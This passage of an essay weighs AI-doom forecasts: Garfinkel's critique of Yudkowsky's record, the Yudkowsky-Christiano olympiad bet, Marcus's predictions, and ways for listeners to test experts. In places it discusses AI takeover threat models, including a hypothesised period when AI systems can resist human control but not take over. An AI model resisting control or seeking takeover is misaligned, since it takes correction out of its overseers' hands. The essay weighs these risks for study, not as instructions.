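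Defenders of the book have two further replies. One is that if optimists and pessimists expect the same things until superintelligence arrives, the optimists' theory is as untestable as the pessimists'. This is correct, so the charge of untestability is no reason to believe the optimists. But it leaves a listener who has only general reasons for confidence in either side with little basis for choosing between them.

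In their other reply, Barnett and colleagues argue that companies made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them, and that this can continue as AI gradually gets stronger. The book says that engineers can test their ideas only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time on a system that is powerful enough. Both sides expect success with weaker systems, so it does little to settle whether the more powerful system will be different. But Barnett and colleagues also predict something the book seems to deny, a long period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but can't take over, so that people can see problems and correct them. If such a period comes, observers will be able to see whether the corrections keep working.

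### Should Yudkowsky's past forecasts count against him?

When a claim is hard to test, people may be tempted to look at the same person's other claims. Garfinkel (2022) did this in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel concluded only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about this risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on it.

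He gave two examples that he considered fairly clear. Yudkowsky guessed, in an essay last updated in 1999 when he was about twenty, that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky forecast superhuman AI by about 2010 and expected his own small team to build it.

Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power might build an AI that would improve itself explosively. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have been central to progress since. Yudkowsky's forecast remains unresolved, so Garfinkel was judging it by what AI researchers now believe. Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky's early case for AI risk had large gaps at a time when Yudkowsky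 already put the chance of doom at around 50%.

One objection is that Garfinkel chose the examples because they were bad, as he said himself. He added that a complete review would look better for Yudkowsky. A list of misses is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims it came from. Someone who makes 100 claims with 90% confidence, and is perfectly calibrated, will be wrong about ten times, which is more misses than Garfinkel lists. The main critic in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* went further, arguing that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, because most people with no embarrassing predictions have made no big ones.

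Another objection is that the clearest examples are old, and Yudkowsky had disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answered that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. The nanotechnology forecast is therefore more relevant than a random youthful mistake, but one similar forecast is still a small sample.

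The two sides also disagreed about what deference is for. The critic thought Yudkowsky's main value lay in identifying which ideas to take seriously, and that people could correct for his overconfidence. In the critic's example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. If we halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%, which is still about double everyone else's.

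Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable probabilities. Another participant showed why the probabilities matter to someone deciding what to fund. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters in only one of every 10,000 possible futures, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%.

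Garfinkel later accepted that he should have either defended his conclusion more fully or simply presented the examples as some evidence about reliability. The examples justify discounting Yudkowsky's stated confidence, but they don't show whether the argument in the 2025 book is wrong. That depends on the book's reasons, which anyone can examine.

Yudkowsky's change of habit is hard to interpret as well. He gave dates when he was young, they turned out to be wrong, and he now declines to give one for superintelligence. He may have learned that timing is difficult, or he may have found a way to avoid further misses. He hasn't stopped making dated forecasts altogether, though. He accepted Caplan's bet about 2030 and made a forecast about mathematics.

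### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for something they could test. They bet their reputations, not money, on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) recorded both forecasts in advance, along with what Christiano would conclude from the result.

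After an email to Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's 16% chance of an AI winning gold as exact. Christiano's own figure was 8%, so a gold medal would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI won gold, the odds would shift in Christiano's favour by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Yudkowsky had more to gain because both thought gold unlikely.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Math Olympiad. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted at first that this met the terms, but a prediction market on the question later resolved yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

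A listener who at first trusted the two men equally should therefore have moved from 50% to 67% for Yudkowsky on this subject. Even that may be too much, since neither had spent more than a few hours on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to barely update. Yudkowsky also wasn't the best forecaster available. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, though he guessed that most AI academics would side with him. A forecast of 30% would have beaten Yudkowsky's by almost as much as his beat Christiano's, while the superforecasters in the XPT, at 2.3%, did worse than both men.

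Christiano had also said he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, roughly doubling the odds of each. But he said he would learn little from it about the nature of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people are already investing heavily, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

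It is even weaker evidence on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Suppose a listener would put the probability of that at 25% if Yudkowsky is the better guide to AI progress and at 20% if Christiano is. If the listener goes from 50% to 67% confident that Yudkowsky is the better guide, their estimate rises from 22.5% to 23.3%.

Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could win and still have time to collect. They found no clean disagreement where Yudkowsky could make a very surprising prediction that would resolve "before the end of days".

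### Marcus's record

Marcus's essay quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the predictions of people who fear AI doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". The olympiad forecast is one exception. Many of the failed predictions also came from people who said AGI was close, a claim Yudkowsky and Soares decline to make in their book.

Marcus forecast that by the end of 2025 no AI system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. This is the clearest of his own dated forecasts to come due, and it was right. His success counts against people who expected AGI that year. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the 2025 forecasts it graded had overestimated AI, though people who publish short-term forecasts tend to be optimists. Marcus's success is much weaker evidence against Brundage, who could have agreed with him about 2025 and still bet on 2027. If Marcus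 gave the outcome a 95% chance and a rival gave it 80%, a listener who had trusted them equally would raise their trust in Marcus only from 50% to 54%.

In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that expecting all the faults on his list to be solved within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". The deadline falls between the summers of 2027 and 2028, so the forecast is still open. It is also safer than it sounds, because one surviving fault would make it true. If there were six faults, each with an independent 80% chance of being fixed in time, the chance of all six being fixed would be only 26%, so Marcus would probably be right even though each fault would probably be fixed. A separate forecast for each fault would be more informative. It is easy to check, for instance, whether a language model can play a hundred games of chess without an illegal move.

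The 2025 olympiad result also bears on Marcus's broader claim. In 2024 a system that combined a language model with conventional symbolic reasoning solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist, but a sceptic could fairly credit the symbolic part. That explanation doesn't apply to the 2025 result if OpenAI's account is accurate, because its model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools. The 2025 result doesn't show that language models can cope with everything on his list, but it counts against the view that they can't carry out long chains of reasoning.

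Marcus also wrote that talk of AGI risk becomes relevant only when AI can outcompete human scientists, and that he saw no sign of this except in menial work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of a Millennium Prize Problem. If mathematicians confirm it, the proof will be the kind of evidence Marcus said he had not seen.

### What a listener can do

A listener can first judge the argument apart from the person making it. They can divide the case for doom into steps, such as whether training produces dangerous preferences, whether people could correct them in time and whether a superintelligence would win, and give each step a probability after reading both sides. Garfinkel's examples help the listener decide how much weight to give Yudkowsky's own probability, which matters mostly for steps the listener can't assess. The examples shouldn't lower the probability of a step whose reasons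 the listener has checked and found convincing.

The next step is to ask each expert for a prediction that should come true before the final outcome and that the other side would call unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares could predict how often AI systems will, as they become more capable, behave in ways no human would in ordinary use, unprovoked. Barnett and colleagues, who expect human-like faults that companies can fix, should give a lower figure. Marcus and LeCun could each name a task that no system made only of a language model will do by 2028.

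Some experts will refuse to answer, and this should be recorded as a refusal, not a failed prediction. If informed people decline to give dates as often as uninformed ones do, which Szilard's example makes plausible, we learn nothing about an expert from a refusal to give one. Declining to name any implication is a worse sign. If 20% of informed experts and 50% of uninformed ones would do so, an expert we had thought 50% likely to be informed would be only 29% likely after declining.
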